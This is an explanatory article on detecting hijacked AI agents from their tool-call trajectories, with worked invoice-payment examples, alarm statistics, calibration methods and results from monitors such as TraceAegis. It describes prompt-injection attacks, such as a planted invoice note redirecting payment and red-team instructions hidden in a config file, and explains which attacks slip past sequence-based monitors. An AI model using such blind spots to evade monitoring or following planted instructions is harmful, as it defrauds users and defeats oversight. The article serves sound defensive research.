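# Detecting anomalies in the action trajectories of AI agents

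## Action trajectories and what a monitor looks for in them

An AI agent is software that uses a large language model (LLM) to carry out a task by operating other programs, such as a mail client, a database or a payment service. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, the other program executes it, and the model receives the result as text. An action trajectory is the ordered record of the agent's steps on one task. It includes the tools called, their arguments, the results and, if logged, the model's stated reasoning. A monitor is a separate program that scores the trajectory and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold.

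Operators monitor agents because they can misunderstand a task, get stuck, or do more than the user asked. But much of the research on monitors concerns indirect prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in content the agent will read while working. Language models have no hard boundary between data and instructions, so an agent that opens an email containing planted instructions may follow them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. The contestants knew more about their targets than most real attackers would, and the organisers treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks, an LLM judge (a general language model prompted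 to decide whether a trajectory is acceptable) found 19.6% of attacked trajectories compromised on average, and newer models did not do consistently better.

Attackers can change their wording, their targets and the tools they aim at, so the useful test of a monitor is whether it detects novel attacks. An attack may be novel because its type, its tools, the user's task or the source of the data was absent from the monitor's training data, and a monitor that detects one kind of novel attack may not detect another.

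### The agent's loop and where the record comes from

At each turn, the model receives the user's request and the history so far, reasons about what to do, and issues a tool call. The tool returns an observation, which is added to the history, and the cycle repeats until the model declares the task finished. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan et al., 2025) describes the agent as a policy, a function that takes the history, the objective and the available tools and returns the next action. Since every observation feeds into the next decision, anyone who can put content into an observation can influence the next call.

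Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, use a compact notation for the record. A trajectory τ of m steps is

τ = (s₁, s₂, …, sₘ), with sₜ = (aₜ, uₜ, oₜ),

where aₜ is the name of the tool, uₜ the arguments and oₜ the observation. Logs that keep the stated reasoning add a fourth element, rₜ. The monitor is a function f that turns a trajectory into a number, together with a threshold θ, and it raises an alarm when f(τ) ≥ θ. Choosing θ is a separate decision from building f. Abbasi and colleagues fixed their main threshold at the value that flags 80% of the attacks in the training data. An operator with no recorded attacks has to choose some other way, for example by the number of alarms that staff can read in a day.

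The contents of the tuple sₜ depend on where the operator captures it. The operator can do so in the agent framework, the software that runs the loop. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a specification for such logs still in "Development" status, defines separate operations for invoking an agent and executing a tool. OpenTelemetry also provides fields for a call's arguments and identifier. In OpenTelemetry's example, a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model calls a tool named get_weather with Paris as the location, and the tool returns rain and 57°F. The full message history is an opt-in field, and OpenTelemetry warns that it is likely to contain personal data, so a framework log may well lack the text that carried an attack.

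A monitor can also use logs from the tool gateway, a component between the agent and its tools. Liu and colleagues designed TraceAegis to use only these logs, which record each tool's input and output and the order of the calls, because the agent's prompts and reasoning are often confidential. Many monitors avoid the model's internals for the same reason. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), for example, contrasts its own detector, which needs only the visible calls, with one that requires the model's attention weights.

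A third source of data is the operating system. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSight* that a framework log can show a successful "execute script" call but miss what the script did, while a system log shows a process writing to a file but not why. Their tool reads the traffic between agent and model and links it to the processes and file accesses that follow. In a staged attack, hidden web text led a coding agent to send out the machine's account file. The tool reduced 521 events to 37, and an LLM given the result flagged the run with high confidence. This was a single demonstration, so it does not provide a detection rate.

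### An invoice agent and three departures

Suppose a company's agent pays supplier invoices. On an ordinary day, it calls read_invoice, which returns a bill of €1,240 from Harbour Paper. It then calls look_up_supplier, which returns the account on file, ending in 88. Finally, it calls schedule_payment with that amount and account.

Suppose an attacker sends an invoice and writes in small print that the supplier has changed banks and payment must go to the account ending in 31. The agent makes the same three calls in the same order but pays account 31. This trajectory is hijacked, meaning that the agent acted on planted instructions. A cruder attack might make the agent email the supplier list to an outside address, which would add a tool the task doesn't need. *ToolFence* (2026), a paper on authorising tool calls, notes that an attack that brings in an irrelevant tool is easy to stop, but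 one that uses only a legitimate payment tool is harder because the tool's name doesn't change.

On another day the agent misspells the supplier's name. The look-up fails, and the agent repeats the same call six times before it corrects the spelling and pays the right account. Zheng and colleagues observed a similar loop in a research agent that kept retrying a web search with the same wrong arguments. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes such runs as process inefficiency, meaning that a shorter trajectory exists with the same outcome.

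In the last example, a customer that is also one of the company's suppliers has paid a bill twice, and the user asks the agent to refund the extra payment. The agent calls read_invoice, look_up_supplier and issue_refund. The whole run is correct, even though issue_refund appears in perhaps one session in a thousand.

| Trajectory | What differs from an ordinary payment | Rare in past records? | Mistaken? | Malicious? |
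|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack | Account number in the last call | Order of tools no, account yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loop | look_up_supplier repeated | Yes | Yes, at little cost | No |
| Refund | issue_refund as the last call | Yes | No | No |

Actions are unusual if they are infrequent, and a monitor can estimate frequency from past records. They are mistaken if they don't fit the user's request, so the monitor needs to know the request. Whether they are malicious depends on whose goal they serve. Actions can have any one of these properties without the others. For example, an agent that routinely skips the supplier check makes a common mistake, and a monitor trained on its logs will learn the omission as normal behaviour. Bad observations can also occur without an attacker. TraceAegis gives the example of a medical triage tool that assigns a cough to the psychiatry department.

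The refund may also be what researchers call a hard negative, a legitimate trajectory that resembles an attack. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) includes 1,500 hard negatives in a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic trajectories, and they fooled the LLM judge that screened the data. To tell hard negatives from attacks, a monitor may need information from outside the steps. *AgentDrift* supplies the user's contacts with each trajectory, since forwarding a document can be routine or theft depending on who receives it. In the invoice example, the supplier register provides this information.

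Being exposed to an attack is also different from being hijacked. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) places the security consequence at the point where the resulting call reaches a real tool, rather than where planted text influences the model. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), one of the two judging methods found that the attacker fully succeeded in 5.6% of 14,560 test runs. In another 21.6%, planted content reached the model but the attack did not succeed even partially. The assessment notes that these runs are still worth examining because they reveal a poisoned source, but a monitor meant to detect hijacks raises a false alarm if it flags them.

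Such a monitor looks for a change of direction. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) describes a successful injection as a harmless opening, a poisoned observation, and later actions that serve the attacker. In AgentDrift, some agents comply with the injection for one or two steps and then return to the user's task, while others carry on normally for a while before taking the one harmful action. The invoice hijack resembles the delayed kind, since the agent does an innocent look-up between reading the small print and making the payment.

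### Why checking one call at a time can fail

Many safeguards approve or refuse each tool call by itself. In the invoice hijack, schedule_payment is a permitted tool and account 31 is a well-formed account number. The fault is a mismatch between the account in u₃, the arguments of the third call, and o₂, the account on file that the second call returned. A check that receives only the third call can't detect this mismatch. Checking calls one at a time also misses the loop, because each repeated look-up is acceptable by itself.

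Permitted calls can also combine to produce a forbidden result. If payments under €5,000 need no human approval, an agent can make three payments of €4,900 on one invoice without approval because each is checked separately. *Mind the GAP* (2026) scores calls one by one but acknowledges this problem with a medical example. An agent queries a patient list and then a medication database, both of which are allowed, and combines the answers into restricted information. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a live agent on a calendar task with a limit on total disclosure. A guard that kept a running total eliminated violations, while one that compared each action with the stated purpose made no measurable difference to their number.

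Pandey and colleagues prove that if a monitor reads whole trajectories one at a time and never raises a false alarm, it cannot catch any violation that is visible only when runs are compared. For example, an assistant might be allowed to tell colleagues which hours are free but forbidden to let the reasons for busy hours affect what it offers. If it proposes ten o'clock when a colleague has an ordinary meeting and eleven when the same slot holds a confidential interview, each run looks acceptable by itself, and only comparing the two shows the leak. The proof does not apply to hijacks like the invoice case, where one record contains the evidence.

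### What a monitor learns from, and when it scores

Monitors differ in the examples they learn from. In benign-only training, developers use only normal trajectories and treat departures from them as suspect, as Liu and colleagues do when they extract rules from an agent's normal runs. Because the monitor has seen no attacks, every attack is new to it, but so are legitimate actions missing from the training data, such as an agent's first refund, and it may flag those too. A monitor reported as benign-only has still drawn on attacks if its developers chose θ by testing it on attack examples.

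Another approach uses synthetic anomalies. In TrajAD, Liu and colleagues take a correct trajectory, alter one step (such as by substituting a wrong tool or adding a pointless detour), and have a language model continue from there. The developers know where the error is because they inserted it, so labeling takes almost no extra work. Each time this is done, it is an open question whether real failures resemble the synthetic ones.

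In the remaining regime, the monitor trains on labelled attacks as well as normal trajectories. For example, Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained DriftNet on AgentDrift. Such a monitor can learn to tell a hijack from a refund if the data contain both. It can also learn the habits of whoever generated the attacks, so results on novel attacks depend heavily on what the researchers held out. An LLM judge falls outside all three regimes if its developers only write a prompt, though nobody outside the model's maker can be sure which attacks its training text described.

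What an alarm can achieve depends on when the monitor scores. A monitor that scores before an action has s₁ to sₜ₋₁ and the proposed aₜ and uₜ, but not oₜ, because the tool has not run. In the invoice case, it could stop the payment. A monitor that scores after each step also has the observation, but it cannot prevent that step. It may still be possible to cancel a payment scheduled for Friday, but not to recall a sent email. TrajAD checks at fixed intervals and, on an alarm, returns the agent to the state before the error. Abbasi and colleagues score each session once, after it ends, and send the alarms to an analyst, so their recall counts hijacks that were identified afterwards, not prevented.

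### Counting alarms

Suppose that a monitor scores 1,000 trajectories, of which 100 are attacks, an attack rate of 10%.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Normal | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, 80/100 = 0.80. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 80/125 = 0.64. The false-positive rate is the share of normal trajectories that raise an alarm, 45/900 = 0.05. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) ≈ 0.71. It is low whenever either one is low. If attacks became rarer and nothing else changed, precision and F1 would fall, but recall and the false-positive rate would stay the same.

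All four figures depend on θ, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen normal trajectory, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a monitor gives two attacks, the emailed supplier list and the changed account number, scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and gives three normal trajectories, the ordinary payment, the loop and the refund, scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. With θ at 0.5, however, the monitor misses the changed account number and raises a false alarm on the refund, so a monitor with a respectable AUROC can still produce a poor set of alarms.

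The figures also depend on what the researchers count as an attack. If the loop counted as an anomaly, as it would in TrajAD, the same five scores would give an AUROC of 4/6, about 0.67. Researchers also differ in how they treat resisted injections. Pinjari and Saint-Germain count them as negatives in AgentDrift, so an alarm on one lowers precision. Abbasi and colleagues test on the same benchmark but leave them out of the main pool and score them separately. Two monitors that behave identically on AgentDrift can therefore have different precision figures.

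## What theory says about detecting attacks as unusual behaviour

*Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* (Gates and Taylor, 2006) traces the idea of finding attacks by looking for unusual behaviour to a 1987 paper by Dorothy Denning. She argued that exploiting a computer system's weaknesses involves abnormal use of it, so abnormal patterns of use could reveal break-ins. The alternative, signature detection, looks for matches to descriptions of known attacks. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) notes that this method has difficulty with unknown intrusions. Anomaly detection needs no list of attacks, so it might catch new ones. It might also catch abuses of legitimate privileges that are hard to define in a policy, such as those by a hijacked agent acting with permissions its operator gave it.

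### Scoring a trajectory by its improbability

A benign-only monitor estimates how probable a trajectory would be if the agent were working normally. One way is to predict each tool from the steps before it and add up the surprise. If P(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁) is the estimated probability of the tool at step t, the score is

f(τ) = −Σₜ log P(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁).

Suppose the invoice agent has looked up a supplier, and that in past sessions it then scheduled a payment 95% of the time and issued a refund 0.1% of the time. With natural logarithms, a payment adds 0.05 to the score and a refund adds 6.9. A mail tool that never appeared in the logs gets a probability close to zero and adds even more, so the monitor can flag the emailed supplier list even though no one described that theft in advance.

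The changed account number doesn't affect this score because the formula covers only tool names. If the developers extend the formula to the tools' arguments, a payment to account 31 becomes improbable, but so does the first payment to any new supplier.

The score also doesn't account for what attackers want. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster et al., 2025), a method for detecting agent runs that will fail, instead uses the probability of the observed scores in failed runs divided by their probability in successful ones. The paper shows that this ratio accumulates evidence of failure faster, in expectation, than any other test of its class. For attacks, the ratio would be P(τ | attack) / P(τ | normal), but training only on benign runs provides only the denominator. Ranking trajectories by how improbable they are in normal runs gives the same order as the ratio only if an attacker is equally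 likely to produce any trajectory. Real attackers favour trajectories that get them money or data, so a harmless loop can score higher than a theft that follows the usual steps.

### When the two assumptions fail

Anomaly detection assumes that attacks are unusual and that normal behaviour is stable enough to learn. Gates and Taylor break these assumptions down further and identify nine in the research on computer networks. One is that anomalous activity is malicious, the converse of assuming that attacks are unusual. The refund in the invoice example is a counterexample. What counts as malicious also varies between sites. For example, file-sharing traffic may be ordinary at a university but forbidden on a military network.

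With agents, the first assumption fails for attacks like the changed account number if the log omits arguments. It also fails if the training data already contained attacks. If an operator trains a monitor on last month's logs, and the same poisoned email arrived every Monday that month, the monitor will learn the agent's hijacked response as normal. Axelsson warns that attackers could deliberately teach a system to accept their behaviour in this way.

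The stability assumption is less likely to hold for agents than for ordinary programs because agents choose their own steps. Ten tools can form 100,000 different sequences of five calls. Most of these would be pointless, but many sensible ones will be missing from any training log. The same request can also produce different steps on different runs, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Normal behaviour also changes suddenly when the operator replaces the model, adds a tool or rewrites the agent's instructions. Retraining on recent logs helps with these changes, but every new batch may contain attacks.

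A test can understate a detector's false alarm rate if it doesn't vary the legitimate activity. Axelsson discusses a large evaluation of intrusion detectors for the US defence research agency DARPA, in which detection rates fell sharply on new attacks while false alarms did not increase. He suspected that false alarms stayed level because the organisers had varied the attacks between training and testing but not the legitimate traffic. Those detectors used signatures, but a test of an agent monitor has the same flaw if it combines new attacks with familiar tasks.

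### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even if both assumptions hold, most alarms can be false. Let N be the number of sessions (one trajectory each), π the attack rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. There are Nπ attacks, of which the monitor catches NπR. There are N(1 − π) normal sessions, of which it flags N(1 − π)F. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms cancels N and gives

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

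Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions and attackers hijack 1% of them. A monitor with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate catches 90 of the 100 hijacks. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 normal sessions, which is 495 false alarms. Precision is 90/585, or about 15%.

| Change to the example | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 100 | 495 | 17% |
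| False-positive rate falls to 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.1% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |
| Attack rate falls to 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

Lowering the false-positive rate greatly increases the share of alarms that are real, but even perfect recall would barely change it. For at least half of the alarms to be real, F must be at most πR/(1 − π), which is about 0.9% in this example.

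Axelsson made this argument for a hypothetical office network that produces a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so that 2 records in 100,000 belonged to an attack. Even a detector that caught every attack record would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. The anomaly detectors whose published results he reviewed had false-positive rates at least ten times higher than his target.

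These figures depend on Axelsson's assumptions, which he called subjective, and he counted log records rather than sessions. Attacks are a larger share of sessions than of records, so an agent monitor may not need a false alarm rate as low as 1 in 100,000. The formula still applies, and Abbasi and colleagues have since measured similarly low precision when testing agent monitors at low attack rates.

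The precision a detector needs depends on the people who read its alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators stop trusting a device long before half of its alarms are false. Researchers have often tolerated more false alarms. Gates and Taylor cite a network detector with a 99.9% detection rate and a 14% false-positive rate. If those rates applied to agent sessions, and 1% of the sessions were attacks, about one alarm in fifteen would be real.

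Rare attacks also make the absence of an alarm look reassuring. In the example, the monitor leaves 9,415 sessions unflagged and only 10 of them are hijacks, so 99.9% of unflagged sessions are safe. That figure would still be 99% for a monitor that never raised an alarm, because only 1% of all sessions are hijacks.

### How false alarms add up over a session

A monitor that scores every step has many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags a normal step with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent, the probability that it flags none of n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ. The share of normal sessions with at least one false alarm is therefore

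1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1% and n = 20, this is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. In the company with 10,000 sessions, about 1,800 normal sessions would raise an alarm, and if recall stayed at 90%, precision would drop to about 5%. To keep the false-positive rate per session at 1%, the rate per step would have to be no more than about 0.05%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the same formula for monitors of language-model agents and calculates that a 5% error rate per opportunity becomes a 64% chance of at least one error over 20 opportunities.

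False alarms within a session are rarely independent. If an invoice comes from a new supplier, the look-up, the account number and the payment may all seem unusual, so false alarms cluster in the same sessions. The share of flagged sessions is 1% if every step of an affected session raises an alarm and no other session does, and 20% if false alarms never occur twice in the same session. Gao shows that, without any assumption about dependence, this share can lie anywhere between p and the smaller of np and 1. Clustering reduces the number of flagged sessions, but it may also mean that the same few users are interrupted repeatedly.

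Repeated scoring can also increase recall. If a monitor has an independent 50% chance of catching each harmful step, it catches a hijack with three such steps 87.5% of the time, but a hijack with a single harmful payment only 50% of the time.

### Why machine learning struggles with intrusions

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning worked well for tasks such as spam filtering and product recommendation but was rarely used in real network defence. The title refers to the closed-world assumption that the training examples cover the kinds of case the system will meet. Learning algorithms are good at recognising things that resemble their training examples, but an anomaly detector has to recognise attacks because they resemble nothing in its training data.

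Sommer and Paxson also note that a poor book recommendation does a shop almost no harm, whereas a false alarm in intrusion detection takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. Network traffic varies enormously even when nothing is wrong, and good data for training and testing are scarce. They also describe a "semantic gap" between what the detector reports, which is that something is unusual, and what the operator needs to know, which is whether it is harmful. Agent logs may narrow this gap because they are readable and often include the user's request. For example, an analyst can dismiss an alarm about a refund in seconds if the log shows that the user asked for one.

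Sommer and Paxson advised researchers who use machine learning for intrusion detection to choose a narrow task and to be clear about which attacks they want to find. An agent that only pays invoices fits this advice better than a general assistant does, because it has few tools and few sensible sequences of actions, and its operator can say what a payment should look like. However, each workflow needs its own training data, and the monitor has to be rebuilt when the workflow changes.

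### Calibrating the threshold

Operators can control the false-positive rate more directly with conformal calibration, which sets the alarm threshold using normal trajectories that the monitor did not see in training. The monitor scores each step of n such trajectories, and the operator records the highest score in each, M₁ to Mₙ. For a new trajectory with highest score M, the operator computes

p = (1 + number of Mᵢ that are at least M) / (n + 1)

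and raises an alarm if p ≤ α, where α is the false-positive rate the operator will accept. With 199 calibration trajectories and α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm if no more than nine of them scored at least as high as the new one. If the new trajectory is normal and comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking. It lands in the top ten with probability 10/200, or 5%. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, set out this guarantee for anomaly detection in general.

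Using the highest score in each trajectory keeps false alarms from accumulating across steps, because α then applies to the whole session. The steps also don't have to be independent. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which applies the method to robots, explains that only whole trajectories need to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), another robotics paper, calculates that the method's false-alarm rate is less than 1/(n + 1) below α.

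The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. Bates and colleagues warn that an operator with an unlucky set may get too many false alarms for as long as that set is in use. Sadhuka and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee, in which the false-positive rate stays below α with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set. This requires at least log δ / log(1 − α) normal trajectories for calibration. With δ = 5%, the minimum is 59 trajectories for α = 5% and 299 for α = 1%. With fewer, the procedure sets an infinite threshold and the monitor never raises an alarm.

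These guarantees depend on deployment data resembling the calibration data. In Gao's tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection against agents, thresholds intended to give a 10% false alarm rate gave rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a study of calibrated limits on tool calls, found that when a threshold fixed under one condition was used under others, violations of the target averaged 4.8% but reached 60% in the worst case. A guarantee may well fail as soon as an agent is given a new tool or a new model.

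Calibration also does not guarantee recall. One of Gao's monitors had an AUROC of 0.92 on AgentDojo, but at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms it detected none of 38 cases containing an attack. (Gao had planned for at least 40 and calls the evidence insufficient.) *PrefixGuard* (2026) calibrated monitors of agent runs to a 10% false-alarm budget, and in 25 of 48 experimental runs they raised no alerts. So many successful trajectories had reached the highest risk level that flagging it would have exceeded the budget. Recall depends on the underlying score. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, calibrated two signals to detect wrong answers to mathematics problems. With about 30% false alarms allowed, a separate checking model caught over 90% of the errors, while the answering model's own word probabilities caught about half.

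Even if guaranteed, a 5% false-positive rate is too high, because the company would still have about 495 false alarms to deal with. Bates and colleagues show that an operator can instead limit the expected share of alarms that are false by applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to a batch of N sessions. The procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is no greater than qk/N, where q is the share of false alarms the operator will tolerate. It then flags the k sessions with the smallest p-values. To flag 100 of 10,000 sessions with q = 50%, each needs a p-value of 0.005 or less, a tenth of the 5% threshold, so the procedure will miss attacks that are only mildly unusual.

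### Adding a second review

Another way to address the base-rate problem is to treat an alarm as a reason to look more closely. Schirmer and colleagues suggest sending the case to a stronger checking model or a person. At the invoice company, reviewers would examine 585 sessions instead of 10,000. If they confirm 90% of the real hijacks among them and wrongly confirm 5% of the false alarms, 81 true alarms and about 25 false ones remain, and precision rises from 15% to about 77%.

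The reviewers cannot recover the ten hijacks that the monitor missed, and they wrongly dismiss nine more, so recall falls to 81%. The gain in precision also depends on the reviewers making different mistakes from the monitor. They see only sessions that already look suspicious, including refunds and other hard negatives. If they wrongly confirm half of the false alarms instead of 5%, precision is about 25%. A reviewer's error rate on ordinary sessions is a poor predictor of their error rate on flagged ones, so researchers need to measure it on sessions that the monitor has flagged.

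### What only measurement can settle

No theorem gives a minimum recall for novel attacks. If hijacked sessions leave records indistinguishable from normal ones, a monitor with a 5% false-positive rate flags only 5% of them. If an attack always uses a tool that normal sessions never use, the monitor may catch every case. An operator cannot learn from calibration on normal data which of these situations to expect, so researchers have to test the monitor on novel attacks.

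The attack rate also has to be measured, and benchmarks cannot supply it because their designers choose how many attacks to include. An operator could estimate it by reading a random sample of sessions, including ones that raised no alarm. If one unflagged session in 1,000 is a hijack, however, an auditor must read about 3,000 unflagged sessions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

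## Experiments with rules and automata learned from normal tool calls

The simplest benign-only monitors store the action sequences that occur in normal runs and flag any sequence they haven't stored. Such a monitor can detect an attack only if the attack changes something about the run that the monitor records.

### Short sequences of system calls

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) tried this idea on ordinary programs in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*. They recorded system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open or read a file. Complex programs rarely repeat a full sequence of calls exactly, but the researchers found that the order of calls over short stretches was very consistent.

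The method slides a window along the record and notes which calls follow each call, and at what distance. In the worked example, a normal run has eight calls and the method looks three places ahead. A second run is identical except that its fourth call is "open" instead of "mmap". This change produces four mismatches, which are pairs not stored from the normal run. For a run of L calls and a look-ahead of k places, the largest possible number of mismatches is k(L − (k + 1)/2). Here that is 3 × (8 − 2) = 18, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

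The main experiments used sendmail, a program that delivers email. Forrest and colleagues sent it 112 test messages that covered as many normal situations as they could think of, including forwarded and bounced mail. These messages generated over 1.5 million system calls, but the store needed only about 1,500 entries, and almost no new ones appeared after the first 3,000 calls. With a window of six calls, every successful break-in through sendmail produced mismatches, at rates of 0.3% to 4.2%. However, a harmless fault, in which two accounts forwarded mail to each other in a loop, had a rate of 1.8%, higher than some of the break-ins.

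The experiments don't provide a false-positive rate. The researchers didn't set an alarm threshold, and they added every mismatch from their normal messages to the store, so those messages necessarily scored zero. They wanted to repeat the work on a mail server in regular use. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji later collected normal behaviour from live users as well as artificial tests for *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998). Critics of the method have complained mainly about false alarms and attackers who imitate normal sequences.

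The same method works on tool calls. Suppose the invoice agent's store contains only the ordinary payment (read_invoice, look_up_supplier, schedule_payment) and the monitor pairs each call with each of the next two. A run of three calls then has three pairs to check.

| Trajectory | Pairs missing from the store | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary payment | 0 of 3 | 0% |
| Payment to the changed account | 0 of 3 | 0% |
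| Supplier list emailed instead of a payment | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Refund instead of a payment | 2 of 3 | 67% |

The theft and the legitimate refund get the same score, and the run with the changed account number gets the score of a normal run. Forrest and colleagues deliberately ignored the parameters of system calls to see how far the simplest definition of normal would go. They expected to miss an intruder who used someone else's account, because such an intruder makes normal calls. With agents, the same method misses an attack that changes only an argument, so later systems have added rules about arguments.

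### How TraceAegis learns its rules

TraceAegis, a system that Liu and colleagues built on tool-gateway logs, learns in what order and under what circumstances an agent uses its tools. Their main example is a clinic agent that takes a patient's symptoms, looks up the recommended departments and fetches a checklist from each one.

The method first assigns each tool a starting level, which is the earliest position at which the tool appears in any normal trajectory. An algorithm then lowers levels until all the trajectories are consistent. If one patient's agent contacts orthopaedics and then psychiatry, and another's contacts them in the reverse order, both departments end up on the same level. The monitor allows tools on the same level to be called in any order.

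TraceAegis then splits each trajectory into execution units, which are paths that take one tool from each level. A visit to orthopaedics and psychiatry becomes two units, which both begin with the symptom and recommendation tools but end with different departments. Without this step, each combination of departments would be a separate pattern, and the training data would need to include all of them.

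In the third step, a language model reads each unit and writes its main action and one set of conditions per tool call. One unit might yield the rule that knee pain leads to orthopaedics, and another that arm pain does. The model merges the rules of units that use the same tools in the same order, so these two become the rule that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. It keeps conditions that appear in most instances and drops outliers.

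To check a new trajectory, TraceAegis splits it in the same way and looks for each unit among those it has stored. An unknown unit raises an alarm. If all the units are known, a language model compares the new conditions with the stored ones, and a mismatch raises an alarm. Two sets of conditions match if at least one item in one set is similar in meaning to an item in the other, regardless of extra or missing items.

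These rules suit the clinic because each department has its own tool, so the symptoms for orthopaedics stay separate from those for psychiatry. The invoice agent pays all its suppliers with one tool, so the conditions for all of them would merge into a single rule. That rule might allow a payment on Harbour Paper's invoice to go to another known supplier's account. It might even allow a payment to account 31 if the amount looked normal, since one matching item is enough to satisfy the rule.

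### Results on the clinic and procurement agents

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on an agent that submits purchase requests at a car manufacturer. Each agent has 1,300 normal trajectories and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal trajectories contain unseen sequences of tools, caused by improper user requests or malicious tool responses. The other half follow familiar sequences but make no sense, as when a patient with back pain is sent to psychiatry. Many of these are errors with no attacker involved, so the results measure how well TraceAegis detects anomalies in general, not only hijacks.

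The researchers compared TraceAegis with LLM judges by testing five language models both as judges and inside TraceAegis. On both agents, all five models had a higher F1 inside TraceAegis. The table gives the results for the two models that did best on the clinic agent.

| Model and agent | Recall, judge | Recall, TraceAegis | F1, judge | F1, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, clinic | 0.777 | 0.970 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
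| GPT-OSS-120B, procurement | 0.490 | 0.933 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
| DeepSeek-V3, clinic | 0.777 | 0.963 | 0.850 | 0.965 |
| DeepSeek-V3, procurement | 0.757 | 0.933 | 0.842 | 0.932 |

TraceAegis was most reliable when tools were called in the wrong order. On the procurement agent, it detected all 150 trajectories with unseen tool sequences with all five models. When the sequence was familiar but the trajectory made no sense, it detected 64 to 130 of 150, depending on the model. On the clinic agent, where each department has its own tool, it detected at least 137 of 150 such trajectories.

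Higher recall sometimes came with more false alarms. Liu and colleagues don't list false alarms, but their precision, recall and accuracy figures for the clinic fit a test set of about 300 normal trajectories. That would mean that with GPT-OSS-120B, the judge raised about 6 false alarms (2%) and TraceAegis about 23 (7.7%). Half of the test trajectories were abnormal. If only 1% were, precision would be about 28% for the judge and 11% for TraceAegis, so the judge would also have the higher F1. With DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis reduced false alarms from about 15 to 10, and it would keep its advantage whatever the share of abnormal trajectories.

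In an ablation, which removes one component at a time, removing the levels reduced performance more than removing the conditions. Without the levels, F1 on the clinic agent fell from 0.948 to 0.499 with GPT-OSS-120B and from 0.965 to 0.756 with DeepSeek-V3. Without the conditions, it fell to 0.892 and 0.908. The language model wrote poor rules when it had to summarise whole trajectories. In one example, it merged visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology into a single pattern and left out the oncology step. Both models did better as plain judges, with no learned profile, than with rules of this quality.

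The two kinds of abnormal trajectory also differ from normal ones in length. Normal clinic trajectories average 4.67 calls, those with unseen sequences 3.41, and the senseless ones 6.63. A monitor that only counted calls might catch some of the abnormal ones, but the comparison with LLM judges doesn't measure how many.

### The red-team test

Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company uses to find software vulnerabilities. The agent collects context, prepares it, analyses code, checks the code as it runs and writes a report. The company's red team, employees who attack its systems to test them, hid instructions in a configuration file that the agent would fetch. Some attacks made the agent write its report before checking the code as it ran. Others replaced a link to code with a script that opened an outside connection. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 altered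 sequences, or 94.3%.

This figure is recall, though the paper calls it accuracy. The researchers don't report how many of the agent's normal runs TraceAegis flagged, so its false-alarm rate in this test is unknown, and a monitor that flagged everything would have found all 140 altered sequences. Those sequences also came from only two types of attack, so they are weaker evidence about novel attacks than 140 independent ones would be. The results do show that the method can work on a production agent with a fixed series of stages, where reversing two stages is a clear violation.

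### An automaton that blocks unfamiliar calls

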